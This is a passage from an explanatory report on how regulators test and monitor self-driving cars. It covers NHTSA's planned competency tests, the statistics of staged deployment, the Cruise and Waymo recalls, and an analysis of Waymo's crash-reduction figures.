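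NHTSA is planning its own tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he wants makers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. That certainty requires published tests, which makes the problem of a known list of tests more pressing. A standard could still provide both certainty and protection if it required a car to pass anywhere within a published range and the agency chose the exact values for its own checks.

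Autoware's results changed between the two versions of Liu and colleagues' study, which suggests another difficulty for competency tests. A US standard would need to specify how many failures a maker is allowed, how often it must repeat each case, and which software updates require new tests.

NHTSA has also proposed removing the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. It is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods, roadworks and encounters with emergency crews.

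### Learning after approval

Regulators who rely on monitoring accept that they will learn some things only after the vehicles are in use. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty during approval. Eriksson identifies three changes from older vehicle regulation: authorities limit where and when a vehicle drives, they judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of how its parts work, and they move more of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of an expanding experiment.

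The statistics support much of his description. No affordable amount of testing before release can demonstrate a very low death rate, so some uncertainty remains when the first passengers get in. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, takes a compatible view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), treating the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

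Eriksson's argument does not show that makers should wait until the uncertainty is gone, because longer testing would not remove it and human drivers would keep crashing in the meantime. It does raise a question of fairness, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, bear some of the risk of robotaxis without having chosen to.

The case for staged deployment is that it limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. Suppose a fault injures someone once every million miles on average, and engineers need 30 days after the first injury to find and repair it. If the cars keep driving, the outcome depends on the size of the fleet:

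| | 50 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per day, at 200 miles per car | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Average time to the first injury | 100 days | 5 days |
| Further injuries during the repair | 0.3 | 6 |

A smaller fleet limits the injuries that follow the first one, because fewer cars repeat the mistake. It does not prevent the first injury, since either fleet drives a million miles on average before that happens. A company could also avoid further injuries by taking every car off the road after the first, but it would have to recognise from that one event that the fault was serious.

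Deploying in stages does little to reveal the rarest dangers. If a fault killed someone once every 100 million miles, 50 cars would take 27 years on average to reveal it. A successful small stage is therefore good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about deaths. Earlier results also may not apply when the ODD expands, since months of safe driving on city streets do not show how the car handles a freeway.

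Monitoring gives earlier warnings if makers report events less serious than a death, but regulators have to decide which ones. The draft global regulation used thresholds such as an injury needing medical attention or a vehicle needing a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that these would catch trivial cases, such as someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy or a minor bump that immobilises a car by damaging a sensor. Higher thresholds would reduce paperwork but also remove some early warnings, because sensor damage that is trivial in one crash may reveal a pattern across a fleet.

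Makers can also track near misses. The European Commission tested two measures of danger, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score is the probability that the measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

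Even a good score produces many false alarms when crashes are rare. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a threshold flags 80% of those stretches and 20% of the rest. Only about one flagged stretch in 25,000 would end in a crash. Such scores are more useful for comparing software versions than for judging a single drive.

### Failures in service

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Liu and colleagues. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change what the software did after a collision.

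We cannot tell from the crash whether Cruise had tested for a person under the car. It may not have, or the ADS may have passed such a test and still misjudged what happened on the street. A test has to continue after the impact to catch this failure, so some published methods would certainly have missed the dragging. In Liu and colleagues' continuous test, for example, each lap ends when the car crashes, so what the car does next is not evaluated.

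According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft global regulation required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed otherwise. A car that obeyed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian. But the Alliance argues that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A stationary car can also endanger traffic behind it, so testers need to examine the risks of staying as well as moving.

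Waymo recalled its robotaxi software in December 2025 because the cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A team writing scenarios from the rules of the road would probably have included stopping for a school bus, but that doesn't establish what Waymo tested or how the cars performed. After the first reports, this was a known unsafe scenario, which ISO 21448 places in area 2. The cars kept failing after those reports, which is evidence that a known problem can be difficult to fix, whatever testing was done earlier.

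By July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. Waymo may still have tested its cars in roadworks. A car can pass with one arrangement of cones and fail with another, and coverage of a tag such as "roadworks" would not reveal the difference.

Self-driving vehicles also interfered with police, fire crews and ambulances. The US transport department warned that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with them is a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. NHTSA planned to meet with developers and asked them to fix the problem.

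Regulators may disagree on what counts as a repair. A British proposal for the UN guidance would allow a maker to meet the requirement partly through remote help, or by letting an officer drive the vehicle away. Morrison objected to relying on emergency crews because they do not bring extra people to move cars. A robotaxi could therefore have an acceptable strategy under the proposed UN guidance and still behave in a way NHTSA considers unacceptable. A useful test would measure whether the car eventually moves and how long it delays the crew.

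### Waymo's crash record

These failures should be weighed against Waymo's overall record. The company reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse over 271 million miles, which implies three such crashes when about 58 were expected.

Three crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it. If crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, which would be a reduction of 85% to 99% from the 58 expected. This calculation treats the human baseline as exact, and any error in it would widen the interval.

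The baseline is the main target for criticism, because a fair comparison needs human crash rates for the kind of city roads that Waymo's cars use, and Waymo publishes the comparison itself. But the baseline would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. If human drivers would have had only 29 serious crashes, half the figure Waymo's comparison implies, the reduction would still be about 90%, with an interval of roughly 70% to 98%.

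Self-driving cars can have a good crash record on average and still fail in the ways described above. A car that passes a stopped school bus puts children at risk but usually hits nobody, so the violation does not appear in crash counts. The record also combines many software versions and cities, so it is weak evidence about how the current software handles any particular situation.

### Crashes in ordinary conditions

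Human drivers commonly encounter school buses, roadworks and emergency vehicles. This fits the claim, cited by Liu and colleagues, that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions.

Cars spend most of their time in ordinary conditions, so the percentage does not show that those conditions are more dangerous. Suppose 99% of miles are ordinary and 91% of crashes happen there. The other 9% of crashes then happen in 1% of the miles, which makes the unusual conditions about ten times as dangerous per mile. The ODD also affects the percentage. If a company keeps its cars off snowy roads, they will have no crashes in snow, however badly they would drive there.

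The claim is still useful for deciding which conditions to examine first. With these figures, halving the crashes in ordinary conditions would prevent about 45% of all crashes, while eliminating all crashes in unusual conditions would prevent only 9%. The priority could change if the unusual crashes were much more severe, because these percentages give minor and fatal crashes the same weight.

The mix of crashes will also change as the cars improve. If engineers eliminated 90% of the ordinary crashes and none of the unusual ones, the unusual ones would make up about half of those that remained.
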